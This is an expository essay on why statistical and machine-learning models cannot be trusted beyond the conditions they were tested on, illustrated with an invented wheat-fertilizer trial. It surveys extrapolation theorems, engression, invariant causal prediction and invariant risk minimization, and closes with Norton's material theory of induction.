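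Forecasters often run a model from many slightly different starting conditions and treat the spread of results as the range of possible outcomes. This allows for errors in the starting values but not for errors in the form of the equations. Those are harder to allow for, because nobody knows how to assign probabilities to all the equations that might have been right. Thompson and Smith argue that in complex systems even a slightly wrong equation can eventually make the forecast probabilities very wrong. They call this the Hawkmoth Effect, after the Butterfly Effect, in which a small error in the starting conditions grows large.

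They suggest two ways out of model-land. For weather-like tasks, forecasters can keep testing the model on new cases and publish how accurate it is at each distance into the future. For climate-like tasks, experts have to judge how far to trust the model. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged that the real global temperature in 2100 had about a two-thirds chance of falling within the range that contained the middle 90% of its models' results. This raised the chance of a result outside the range from one in ten to about one in three. The adjusted figure reflects the uncertainty better than the raw output, but it depends on the judgement of experts who had worked on the models, and nobody can check it against a long record of similar forecasts.

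A model can at least include a warning for when it is run outside the conditions its data cover. In Thompson and Smith's forecasting systems, a "purple light" warns users not to interpret the output in the usual way, for instance because the simulation has entered a region where there are no data. The wheat program could have had a similar warning for doses above 100 kg. Such a check would not have helped the economists, because their models had no variable for the health of the banks.

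## Why tests on a limited range leave the rest open

A warning light for doses above 100 kg would not have shown the planner what 500 kg does to wheat, and neither would a better analysis of the same plots. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that

Y = f(X) + noise,

where X is the dose, Y the yield, f the causal function that turns doses into yields, and the noise everything else that affects yield. A set of interventions on X is support-extending if it gives X some values outside its support in the data. A rule that every farm must use 80 kg does not extend the support, because plots in the trial received 80 kg. A rule that every farm must use 500 kg does.

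They take a prediction rule's average squared error under the worst of the interventions and subtract the smallest worst-case error that any rule could achieve. The difference is the extra error that comes from not knowing the true model. For interventions that stay inside the support, knowing f on the support is enough to remove this extra error, at least for the broad types of intervention they consider. So the agronomists could safely predict the result of moving every farm to 80 kg, even though doses varied in the trial.

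Proposition 4.7 applies outside the support. Suppose that f can be any continuous function (a curve without jumps) and that the interventions reach a whole interval of untested doses. Then for any continuous prediction rule and any number c, however large, some model fits the data perfectly but makes the rule's extra error at least c. This is true even if the data determine f exactly at every tested dose.

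### Two curves that agree up to 100 kg

The proof needs only two curves. Let f be the true wheat curve, and suppose the trial has revealed it perfectly up to 100 kg. For any number M, define a second curve by

f_M(x) = f(x) for x up to 100,

f_M(x) = f(x) + M(x − 100)/400 for x above 100.

The second curve gives the same yields as the first at every tested dose, and it has no jump. At 500 kg the true gain is 0, while the second curve gives a gain of M. If M is 20, the second curve matches the agronomists' straight line at 500 kg. Suppose someone predicts a gain of p tonnes at that dose. If the field followed the curve with M = p + 1,000, the trial would have given the same yields, but the prediction would be wrong by 1,000 tonnes.

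We can tell that yields of that size are absurd only because we know things about wheat that the trial did not show. Requiring a smooth curve does not help much, because if we replace (x − 100)/400 with its cube, the two curves also have the same slope and curvature at 100 kg and still differ by M at 500 kg.

More plots do not help either. *Position* (2026) proves that when two mechanisms produce the same distribution of data but give different answers to a question, any procedure for answering it from the data must be wrong at least half the time under one of them. Because the data have the same distribution, the procedure gives each answer as often under one mechanism as under the other, but an answer that is right under one is wrong under the other. This holds for any sample size.

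### Restricting the possible curves

Extrapolation is possible if we rule out enough curves in advance. Proposition 4.4 covers classes of functions in which any two members that agree on the support agree everywhere. Straight lines form such a class because two points determine a line, and quadratic curves do because three points determine a quadratic. Smooth curves that continue as straight lines beyond the support also form such a class. Christiansen and colleagues use this last class in their estimation method.

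For the wheat field, the three classes give different predictions at 500 kg. The straight line predicts a gain of 20 tonnes and the quadratic predicts 0. A curve that follows the quadratic up to 100 kg and then continues straight at the slope it has reached, 0.03, predicts 4 + 0.03 × 400 = 16 tonnes. The last two fit the trial equally well, however many plots it has. The proposition shows that choosing a class settles the prediction, but it gives no way to choose the class.

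Even knowing the right class of curves may help little if the data contain small errors. Suppose the trial determines the curve to within 0.01 tonnes at every dose from 0 to 100 kg, and we know the curve is a polynomial, a sum of powers of the dose. The possible error at 500 kg depends heavily on the highest power we allow.

| Highest power of the dose | Largest possible error at 500 kg (tonnes) |
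| --- | --- |
| 1 (straight line) | 0.09 |
| 2 (quadratic) | 1.6 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 518 |

Some methods assume only that the function is analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are all analytic. In theory, an analytic function's values on any interval determine its values everywhere else. *ANGLE* (2026), which extends an extrapolation method to outcomes that are angles, relies on this property. But analytic functions include polynomials of every degree, so even if the error inside the tested range is tiny, the error outside it can be arbitrarily large.

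A weaker assumption limits how steep the curve can be. Suppose the slope never exceeds K in either direction, and let δ be the distance from the dose in question to the nearest tested dose. Two curves that agree at that tested dose can each move by at most Kδ over this distance, so they end up at most 2Kδ apart. Proposition 4.5 accordingly limits the extra worst-case squared error to 4δ²K². This bound requires every intervention to break any link between the dose and hidden influences such as soil quality, as a planner does by prescribing one dose for every field. If only some interventions do so, the bound grows by 4δK times the standard deviation of the noise.

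With K = 0.05 tonnes per kilogram, the bound gives these results:

| Dose (kg) | δ (kg) | 4δ²K² | Square root (tonnes) | Possible gain (tonnes) | True gain (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 4.29 |
| 250 | 150 | 225 | 15 | −3.5 to 11.5 | 6.25 |
| 500 | 400 | 1,600 | 40 | −16 to 24 | 0 |

At 110 kg the bound is tight enough to be useful. At 500 kg it is almost useless, because it allows an error of 40 tonnes, twice the gain that the straight line predicts. A cautious planner who maximized the lowest possible gain would not go above 100 kg, because each additional kilogram reduces that gain by 0.05 tonnes.

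The value of K is an assumption. In the invented field 0.05 happens to be exactly right, since the slope falls from 0.05 at zero to −0.05 at 500 kg, but the trial shows only slopes between 0.03 and 0.05. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, propose taking such limits from the data by assuming that the function behaves no more extremely outside the observed range than inside it. For slopes, this means that the wheat curve keeps rising by between 0.03 and 0.05 tonnes per kilogram. The gain at 500 kg would then lie between 16 and 24 tonnes, a range that excludes the true value.

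The method also works with the rate at which the slope changes. In the wheat field this rate is constant, so the upper and lower limits coincide and the method correctly predicts a gain of exactly 0 at 500 kg. But the user has to decide whether to apply the assumption to the slope or to its rate of change, and both versions fit the trial perfectly. Both would fail if the stalks began to fall over at 200 kg and yields dropped suddenly.

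Statisticians who study floods and storms extrapolate by making assumptions about extremes. According to a review by Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, the largest values of many quantities follow one family of distributions, so moderately large observations carry information about larger ones. *Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) applies a similar idea to the relation between two variables. It transforms both to a common scale and assumes that their relation becomes simple near the edge of the data. These methods have error guarantees that extend some distance beyond the largest observation.

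They are better suited, though, to rare events that nature will eventually produce than to extreme values that someone chooses. The review assumes that the extreme cases come from the same distribution as the rest of the data. The agronomists chose 100 kg as their ceiling, so the doses in their trial include no rare high values that could hint at what happens above it. The review also notes that AI weather models, which learn from past data, do worse than physical models on record-breaking events.

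### Noise that enters before the curve

Another group of methods looks for information about untested doses in the scatter of the data. Suppose that the soil already contains some nitrogen and that the amount varies from plot to plot. A plot given 100 kg whose soil has 30 kg more than usual then behaves like a typical plot given 130 kg. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, call this pre-additive noise, because it adds to the dose before the curve turns dose into yield:

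Y = g(X + η).

In the more common model, Y = g(X) + η, the noise changes the yield after the dose has had its effect, as pest damage might, so it gives no information about higher doses.

For example, suppose that soil nitrogen is the only source of scatter in yield and that more nitrogen always means more grain. The median plot at each dose has typical soil, so the medians trace the curve from 0 to 100 kg. Suppose also that, among plots given 60 kg, the one at the 95th percentile of yield gains 3.69 tonnes, as much as the median plot gains at 90 kg. Its soil must then hold 30 kg more nitrogen than typical soil. The 95th-percentile plot among those given 100 kg has the same extra 30 kg, so its gain of 4.81 tonnes is the value of the curve at 130 kg, where the straight line would have predicted 5.2.

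Shen and Meinshausen prove that if the noise never exceeds some amount η_max, their method, engression, recovers the curve up to η_max beyond the highest tested dose. More noise therefore extends the range it can recover. But the ranking works only if the curve keeps rising, since past a peak the plots with more nitrogen yield less. The proof requires the curve to rise from η_max below the highest tested dose to η_max above it. To learn about 500 kg from the trial, the agronomists would need soils that differ by 400 kg of nitrogen, and yields that rise all the way to 500 kg. In the invented field, yields peak at 250 kg, so the second condition fails. To use engression to test whether heavy doses do net harm, the agronomists would already have to assume that they don't.

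Shen and Meinshausen tested engression on air quality data, using hydrocarbon levels to predict levels of nitrogen oxides. They trained on the lowest quarter of the hydrocarbon readings. Above that range, engression stayed accurate for some distance and then drifted moderately, while predictions from ordinary regression with the same neural networks scattered widely. They also analyzed a simple case with a quadratic curve, only two tested values, and noise that actually adds to the outcome. In this case, engression approaches the straight line through the two average outcomes, which they consider a useful fallback. For wheat tested at 0 and 100 kg, that line is y = 0.04x, which the planning program used to arrive at 500 kg.

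Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, do not need a curve that always rises. In their model an action A changes an intermediate variable Z, which then changes the outcome:

Z = MA + V,

Y = ℓ(Z) + U.

For wheat, A could be the dose, Z the nitrogen available to the crop, V the soil's own contribution, and U other influences on yield. Plots with very rich soil would then show directly how a large amount of nitrogen affects the crop, including any harm. The expected yield at an untested dose a is the average of ℓ(Ma + V) over the soils. Rich soil may also help the crop in other ways, but the method can correct for this because subtracting the dose's contribution from Z gives V for each plot.

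This requires the available nitrogen to rise in a straight line with the dose, even beyond the tested doses, and V to vary widely enough to cover every possible value. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that average yields at the tested doses are not enough on their own to predict yields at untested doses, even if the model is correct. They also show how to reconstruct Z from other observations when it can't be measured, up to a change of scale and origin, under similar assumptions. The method still extrapolates a straight line, but from fertilizer to soil nitrogen rather than from fertilizer to grain. A straight line may be easier to defend there, although heavily fertilized soil can lose a larger share of its nitrogen to groundwater.

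### New combinations of tested causes

Experimenters can also go beyond what they have tested by combining causes they tested only separately. In *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025) study experiments that switch off genes in cells, where there are too many combinations of genes to test them all. They assume that each change shifts some hidden variables by a fixed amount and that the shifts add up. If the tested changes are varied enough and some technical conditions hold, the data determine the effect of any linear combination of those changes.

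The guarantee does not cover a gene that nobody has switched off. In one of the paper's examples, two experiments reveal the hidden variables completely, but the effect of a third gene remains unknown. The guarantee would cover 500 kg of fertilizer after a test of 100 kg, since five times a tested dose counts as a linear combination, but only because the model assumes that five times the dose shifts the hidden variables five times as far. On real data from combined gene perturbations, the paper's method did better than earlier deep learning methods and about as well as a linear version of itself.

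Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, use pre-additive noise to predict how drugs interact when the data cover only one drug at a time. Their proof covers any combination of doses within each drug's tested range. At higher doses, it covers only the part of the effect that comes from interaction. They tried the method on two large collections of cancer drug experiments. In one, with 38 drugs, they trained on 11,856 measurements of single drugs and predicted 358,560 measurements of pairs. The average squared error was 1.05, compared with 1.68 for a model that adds up the drugs' separate effects. In the other, with 101 drugs, the additive model did better, with an error of 0.73 compared with 0.82 for their method.

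Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) bring several such results into one framework in *Concept Modulation Models*. They show that if two models agree under all the observed conditions, they also agree under a new condition exactly when certain equations that link them under the observed conditions still hold. Whether these equations still hold depends on the structure the researcher assumes.

### The argument premise by premise

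The argument against predicting the yield at 500 kg from the trial has three premises:

- Two curves that agree from 0 to 100 kg make every possible result of the trial equally likely.
- For any curve that fits the trial, there is a rival that agrees with it up to 100 kg and differs greatly at 500 kg.
- The planner has no other evidence about which of them is right.

If all three premises are true, the trial gives the planner no reason to prefer one curve's prediction to the other's, and any single prediction will be off by at least half the gap between the curves under at least one of them. Each method of extrapolation has to assume that at least one premise is false.

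| Method | What it assumes | What it denies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight lines or quadratics | The curve belongs to a class that its tested part determines | That there is a rival curve |
| Slope limit (Christiansen and colleagues) | The slope never exceeds K | That the rival can differ greatly near the tested range |
| Pfister and Bühlmann | The curve is no more extreme outside the range than inside it | That the rival can differ greatly |
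| Shen and Meinshausen | The noise adds to the dose, and yield always rises | That both curves make the results equally likely |
| Saengkyongam and colleagues | The dose adds to an intermediate variable in a straight line, and that variable varies widely | That both curves make the results equally likely |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | The effects of separate changes add up in hidden variables | That there is a rival model for linear combinations of tested changes |

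Knowledge of how fertilizer damages plants would count against the remaining premise, since it is evidence that did not come from the trial.

### Whether the trial can test the assumption

Data from inside the tested range can show that some of these assumptions are false. More plots at 50 kg, for example, would show that the straight line is wrong. The agronomists could also check whether the noise adds to the dose. If it does, plots at the 95th percentile should have the same advantage in kilograms of nitrogen at every dose. If the scatter comes from pests instead, plots at the 95th percentile might gain 1.05 tonnes more than the median at every dose. The earlier calculation would then give an advantage of 30 kg at a dose of 60 kg but only 24 kg at 20 kg, and this mismatch would show that the noise doesn't add to the dose. If the true curve were a straight line, the two kinds of noise would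 look the same.

But the trial cannot support what an assumption implies about untested doses. Let S be the hypothesis that the quadratic holds up to 500 kg, and R the hypothesis that the curve follows the quadratic up to 100 kg and then departs from it, with the noise adding to the yield in both cases. By Bayes' theorem,

P(S | data) / P(R | data) = P(S) / P(R) × P(data | S) / P(data | R).

Both hypotheses predict the same results at every tested dose, so the last ratio is 1 and the trial leaves the odds between them unchanged. R has also passed any test that the quadratic passed and the straight line failed. A planner who thinks R much less likely than S must have thought so before seeing the data.

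A common check is to hide part of the data and try to predict it. The agronomists could draw a line through the results at 0 and 50 kg and use it to predict the gain at 100 kg. The line would give 4.5 tonnes instead of 4, a useful warning that it fails beyond the points used to draw it. The quadratic would pass this check, but so would every curve that departs from it only above 100 kg. Passing shows that the assumption worked from 50 to 100 kg, but the planner still has to assume that it works from 100 to 500 kg.

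Success on similar problems is evidence from outside the trial, but the drug experiments show that it can be unreliable. Šola and colleagues' method did better than the additive model in one collection and worse in the other, although both tests went from single drugs to combinations. They also found that data on single drugs give little indication of how many interaction terms the model should have, and that results on new combinations are a better guide.

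Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, argues that inferring causal effects from observational data alone requires some assumptions that cannot be falsified. The agronomists avoided many such assumptions for doses up to 100 kg by randomizing the doses. They can test their assumption about higher doses more easily, by growing more wheat. A few plots at 300 kg would be enough to reject the straight line. The nearest tested dose to 500 kg would then be 200 kg away instead of 400, and with K = 0.05 the possible error at 500 kg would fall from 40 tonnes to 20.

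## Why a finite set of environments does not prove invariance

A relation can also fail at doses agronomists have tested thoroughly, because background conditions have changed. For example, 80 kg of fertilizer may do much less for wheat on sandy soil or in a drought. An obvious precaution is to repeat the trial on several farms and rely only on relations that hold on all of them. Statisticians and AI researchers have turned this precaution into formal methods. Their proofs show that holding on every sampled farm can be very weak evidence that a relation will hold elsewhere, depending on how the farms differ.

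### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen describe invariant causal prediction in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. A statistician starts with data from several environments and a list of variables that might affect the outcome, such as fertilizer, rainfall and leaf greenness. For every subset of the list, including the empty one, the statistician tests whether the outcome depends on those variables in the same way in every environment. In a linear model, this means the coefficients and the distribution of the leftover errors are the same. The method reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

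Suppose the direct causes have the same relation to the outcome in all these environments, and the test wrongly rejects a true relation at most 5% of the time. Then there is at least a 95% chance that every variable the method reports is a direct cause. This is because the full set of direct causes passes the test with at least 95% probability, and when it passes, no variable outside it can appear in every subset that passes.

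This guarantee limits false discoveries, but the method can still miss causes. With only one environment it reports nothing, because the empty subset passes. Even three environments may not be enough. In one of the paper's counterexamples, two causes both raise the outcome, but the second tends to fall when the first rises:

X₃ = −X₂ + ε₃

Y = X₂ + X₃ + ε

Substituting gives Y = ε₃ + ε. Fixing X₂ at zero still gives Y = ε₃ + ε, while fixing X₃ at zero instead gives Y = X₂ + ε. If X₂ and ε₃ have the same distribution, Y has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty subset passes and the method reports neither cause. For linear models with normally distributed noise, the paper proves that the method finds all the causes if a separate experiment fixes each variable at a value other than its usual average.

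The method also assumes that no environment directly interferes with the outcome, as a hailstorm would. Its guarantee is about which variables are causes, so we still have to assume that their relation to the outcome will be the same on the next farm. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), the direct causes are rarely the only set that passes, because any larger set that includes them also passes if it contains no effects of the outcome. The direct causes are the smallest set that passes, but only if the environments meet two conditions.

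### A false invariance on two farms

Suppose that on three farms, each 25 kg of fertilizer adds exactly one tonne of grain per hectare, up to 100 kg. Fertilizer also makes the leaves greener and the stalks taller, by amounts that depend on the soil and the variety of wheat. An analyst notices that on farms A and B the gain in yield is always

(extra greenness + extra height) / 8,

with greenness in points on a meter and height in centimetres.

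| Farm | Extra greenness per tonne gained (points) | Extra height per tonne gained (cm) | Prediction for a plot that gains 4 tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The analyst can see that greenness alone is unreliable, because each extra tonne of grain goes with 2 extra points on one farm and 6 on the other. Height alone is just as unreliable. But greenness and height together rise by 8 points per tonne on both farms, so the combined rule is exact there, and more data from A and B would only confirm it. On farm C they rise by 12 points per tonne, so the rule predicts a gain of 6 tonnes for a plot that gains 4.

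Invariant causal prediction avoids this mistake, but it may report no causes. Suppose the farms use different doses on average, so that the empty subset fails. On farms A and B, the dose passes by itself, and greenness and height pass together. These two subsets have no variable in common, so the method reports nothing. When farm C is added, only subsets that include the dose pass, and the method reports the dose. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) contains simulations with the same pattern, in which two sets of features pass in two environments and only one still passes when a third environment is added. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) excludes such cases by assuming that unreliable predictors cannot exactly make up for a missing reliable one, as greenness and height do for the dose on farms A and B.

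A third farm helps test the rule only if the points of greenness and centimetres of height that go with a tonne of grain there don't add up to 8. If a tonne went with 5 points of greenness and 3 cm of height, the sum would again be 8 and the rule would pass, as it would on a hundred more farms like that one.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables, but a photograph consists of pixels, and no single pixel causes anything of interest. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a way to learn suitable features from the data. Their motivating example is a neural network that has to tell cows from camels. Most of its pictures of cows show green pasture and most of its pictures of camels show desert, so it may learn to rely on the background and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Suppose pasture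 appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and pasture varies, but cows have the same shape in both countries, so a method that keeps only stable relations should learn the shape.

The method splits the network into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns features into a prediction. Let Rᵉ be the average error in environment e. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) chooses Φ and w to

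minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to w ∈ arg min Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

The second line requires the same w to be the best classifier in every environment, given the features. If Φ includes the background colour in the features, the best weight for that colour differs between the two countries, so no single w is best in both.

This constraint is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

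minimize Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ(∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)²].

Here Φ produces the whole prediction and w is a single number that multiplies it. The penalty is zero if, in each environment, scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method, IRM, on images of handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Each digit was red or green, and its colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 75% possible without using colour.

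Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that learning invariances across training environments would give "extrapolation powers". For linear models, they proved that a relation invariant across enough sufficiently different training environments is invariant across all the environments they allow. They could not prove anything similar for nonlinear models. They also acknowledged that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect good predictions for inputs not covered by the data from any training environment.

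### How many environments a linear model needs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that the number of environments IRM needs depends on the number of unreliable features. In the paper's model, each example has a label of +1 or −1. It also has some reliable features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and dₑ unreliable ones, whose averages for each label differ between environments. The learner receives only a mixture of all the features but has unlimited data from each of E environments.

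Suppose the observed data are a linear mixture of reliable and unreliable features. If the number of training environments, E, is greater than the number of unreliable features, dₑ, then barring rare coincidences, every useful linear rule that satisfies the constraint of invariant risk minimization (IRM) ignores the unreliable features. If E is dₑ or less, and the unreliable features' averages in each environment are not linear combinations of one another, some rule that uses unreliable features also satisfies the constraint. That rule has lower training error than the best rule that ignores them, so it scores better under IRM's objective.

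The farms show where this threshold comes from. Give greenness a weight of a and height a weight of b. The rule is exact on each farm if

2a + 6b = 1 (farm A)

6a + 2b = 1 (farm B)

6a + 6b = 1 (farm C).

The first two equations have the solution a = b = 1/8, but no weights solve all three. Each farm adds an equation and each unreliable measurement adds an unknown, so a false invariance can usually hold across all the farms unless they outnumber the unreliable measurements. With 1,000 such measurements, the analyst would need at least 1,001 farms. Rosenfeld and colleagues think real datasets are unlikely to meet this condition.

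### A predictor that is invariant only near its training data

For nonlinear rules, counting environments no longer proves invariance. Rosenfeld and colleagues (Theorem 6.1) construct a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in training but is not invariant elsewhere.

Suppose there are 1,000 unreliable features, each varying with a standard deviation of 1 around an average that depends on the environment and the label. We can treat each set of 1,000 averages as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space and call it a centre. An example differs from its centre by about 1 in each of the 1,000 directions, so it almost always lies about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 away. The construction has three steps:

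1. Draw a ball of radius √1,500 ≈ 38.7 around every centre in the training data.
2. Inside the balls, predict from the reliable features alone.
3. Outside the balls, predict from all the features, as ordinary training would.

By the theorem's bound, only about 3 in 100 trillion training examples fall outside the balls. Inside the balls, the predictor matches the ideal one that ignores unreliable features, so IRM's penalty is almost zero. Outside them, it makes smaller errors than the ideal predictor, so IRM may even select it instead. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that distinguishing the two predictors would take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of unreliable features.

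Suppose a new environment has centres that are 30 away from every training centre. This is a moderate change, less than the usual distance between an example and its own centre. The squared distance from a new example to a training centre is about 30² + 1,000 = 1,900, so the distance is about 43.6 and the example lies outside the ball. Almost every new example is therefore outside all the balls, where the predictor uses the unreliable features. (The theorem's own bound is cruder and requires a shift several times larger.) If the link between these features and the label is reversed and strong enough, the predictor is wrong on at least about 97.5% of examples.

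Proposition 4.7 uses a similar construction, with curves that agree at every tested dose. But Theorem 6.1 only shows that such a predictor exists, and a network may never learn anything like it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, note that the example depends on training environments that barely overlap, so the predictor can in effect memorize where they are.

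### A test that every environment passes

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that requires no memorizing. They reduced the coloured digits to two inputs, shape and colour, each of which points to one label or the other. Shape matches the label 90% of the time everywhere. Colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. These are the errors (half the average squared difference between prediction and label):

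| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a single multiplier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical penalty approximates the version with a single multiplier, which does worse than ordinary training in the test. That version predicts 0.96 when shape and colour both point to +1, but 0.29 when shape points to +1 and colour to −1, so it uses colour.

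Adding more training environments does not rule out this predictor. It passes in an environment if scaling its predictions up or down would not reduce its error there, which is the case when the average of (prediction)² equals the average of (prediction × label). Both averages are linear in how often colour matches the label, so if they are equal at two different frequencies, they are equal at all of them. The predictor therefore passes in every environment, including the one where it does badly. Kamath and colleagues show that IRM with a single multiplier would still choose it after adding any number of training environments in which colour matches the label more than 72% of the time.

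Real networks did not fail as badly. When Kamath and colleagues trained them on coloured digits with these frequencies, IRM did about as well as ordinary training. They also point out that the original experiment chose IRM's settings partly by how well they performed in the test environment, which favoured the method.

With limited data, sampling noise makes almost every relation differ between datasets, so a usable test has to tolerate small differences. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that this tolerance can let a test accept unreliable features if the training environments are very similar. The penalty for these features may be small in every training environment but large in the test environment.

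### When a few environments are enough

Two environments can be enough if the data vary between environments in a sufficiently regular way. Kamath and colleagues consider a family of environments indexed by a parameter between 0 and 1. If the data merely change continuously with the parameter, even training on every setting between 0 and ¼ may not reveal which relations hold at all settings. But if the data change analytically and the inputs and outputs have finitely many possible values, IRM with the full constraint can find these relations from almost any two settings. As with analytic dose curves, the assumption of analyticity justifies extending the conclusion from the tested settings to the rest.

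Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, proved that IRM comes close to the ideal predictor in certain polynomial models, where ordinary training remains biased even with unlimited data. The number of environments in their result grows like nᵖ, where n is the number of inputs and p is the degree of the polynomial. They found no clear advantage for IRM when the environments differ only in how common each input is. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, obtained a guarantee for nonlinear models by assuming that the outcome depends on its hidden causes in the same way in every environment, including unseen ones, and by restricting the distributions of the hidden variables.

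Recent work has greatly reduced the number of environments needed to find causal structure. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two environments plus a base one can identify the causal diagram for a broad class of models. In simulations with five variables, *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) recovered the causal order from three environments with 25 to 30% less error than random guessing. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the number of environments need grow only with the logarithm of the number of hidden causes, so squaring the number of causes doubles the number of environments needed.

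These results rest on assumptions about which mechanisms stay the same and how the environments differ. The assumption about how they differ is essential. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers environments that can differ only in the average of the unreliable features for each label. If those averages are the same in every environment, no amount of data can separate the reliable features from the unreliable ones. According to *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026), IRM and several newer methods generally need sufficiently varied interventions to guarantee that they find the causes.

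### Whether more varied environments would solve the problem

Testing more farms, and more varied ones, often helps, as farm C showed. With a random sample of farms, the analyst can even draw a conclusion without knowing how many features are unreliable. Suppose the analyst fixes a rule in advance and it passes on 100 farms chosen at random. If the rule failed on 3% or more of all farms, the chance of it passing on all 100 would be at most 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The analyst can therefore be fairly confident that the rule fails on fewer than 3% of all farms.

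That conclusion applies to existing farms chosen at random. A planner who buys land wherever the rule predicts the largest gains will tend to pick farms like C, where the prediction is too high, even if such farms are rare.

Covering every possible environment would remove this risk, but *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) calls the requirement for "sufficient and diverse training domains" impractical. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments did cover the possible ones, ordinary training should work as well as IRM. Designers can also vary irrelevant features themselves, for example by putting the same cow on many backgrounds. AI developers have used a similar method to train reward models (networks that score the outputs of other AI systems) to ignore irrelevant features. This only works for features that someone has recognized as irrelevant.

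Testing more farms also cannot show whether a rule depends on a condition that all the farms share. The rule that 25 kg of fertilizer adds a tonne of grain uses the true cause and held on farms A, B and C, but no plot there received more than 100 kg. Testing a thousand more farms with the same maximum would not show whether the rule holds at 500 kg.

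## What can justify trust beyond the tests

Some extrapolations are very reliable. Physicists can measure the strength of gravity between small weights in a laboratory and use the result to calculate how much energy a rocket needs to reach space. Pfister and Bühlmann contrast this with using a drug trial on adults to predict the drug's effect on infants. Both predictions go beyond the data, but physicists know how gravity depends on mass and distance, while doctors only partly understand how the drug works.

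### Facts that license an inference

The philosopher John Norton, in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), compares two inferences of the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all bismuth does. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all wax does. The first is so safe that chemistry books print melting points after a few measurements, but the second is weak. This is because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature.

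Norton concludes that no general rule separates good inductions from bad ones. Each good induction depends on a fact about its own subject, which Norton calls its material postulate. Such facts hold only within a limited domain and can have exceptions. The element sulfur, for instance, comes in several forms with different melting points.

The same goes for fitting curves. People often prefer a straight line to a quadratic because it is simpler, but Norton points out that what counts as simple depends on the choice of variables and of the family of curves. For a growing population the natural choice is an exponential, even though writing one as a polynomial takes infinitely many terms. Economists also have to choose a curve when they predict how a tax would affect sales at prices nobody has yet charged. *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues,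 2021) argues that fitting past prices best is no reason to trust a curve beyond them, and that the main use of theory is to justify assumptions that do extend further. Its example is the theory that people buy less of a product when its price rises. That theory predicts that a tax would cut sales, but not whether it would cut them by 5% or 50%.

Norton's account also explains why a farmer can trust a trial that stopped at 100 kg of fertilizer per hectare to predict the effect of 101 kg. The extra kilogram is a tenth of a gram per square metre. Spreaders vary by more than that, so parts of the 100 kg plots have already received the higher dose. This variation does not justify a prediction for 500 kg.

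One advantage of looking for the fact that would justify extrapolating beyond the tests is that people can check it. If the planner has to defend the claim that each kilogram of nitrogen adds the same amount of grain all the way to 500 kg, any agronomist can reply that cereals stop responding well before that. The risk is harder to judge when the planner defends the straight line by its fit and simplicity.

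The fact that licenses an induction is usually learned by another induction, which needs its own licensing fact. Norton replies that tracing these facts back is ordinary scientific work and may end harmlessly, but he admits that nobody has shown where it ends. The planner has a more specific problem, because an inference about 500 kg needs some fact about what happens at 500 kg, and someone must have had a way to learn it. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) makes a different objection, that the main disputes about induction are about its proper standards and aims. Two planners could agree on every fact about wheat and still disagree about how sure they should be before risking a harvest.

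### Mechanisms and their parts

Knowing how a cause works is one thing that can justify trusting a relation beyond the tested range. An agronomist who knows that nitrogen makes stalks taller and heavier, and that heavy stalks fall over, would expect the straight-line relation between nitrogen and yield to fail at some dose, even with no data from plots above 100 kg. This knowledge gives the rough shape of the curve but not the dose at which yield starts to fall.

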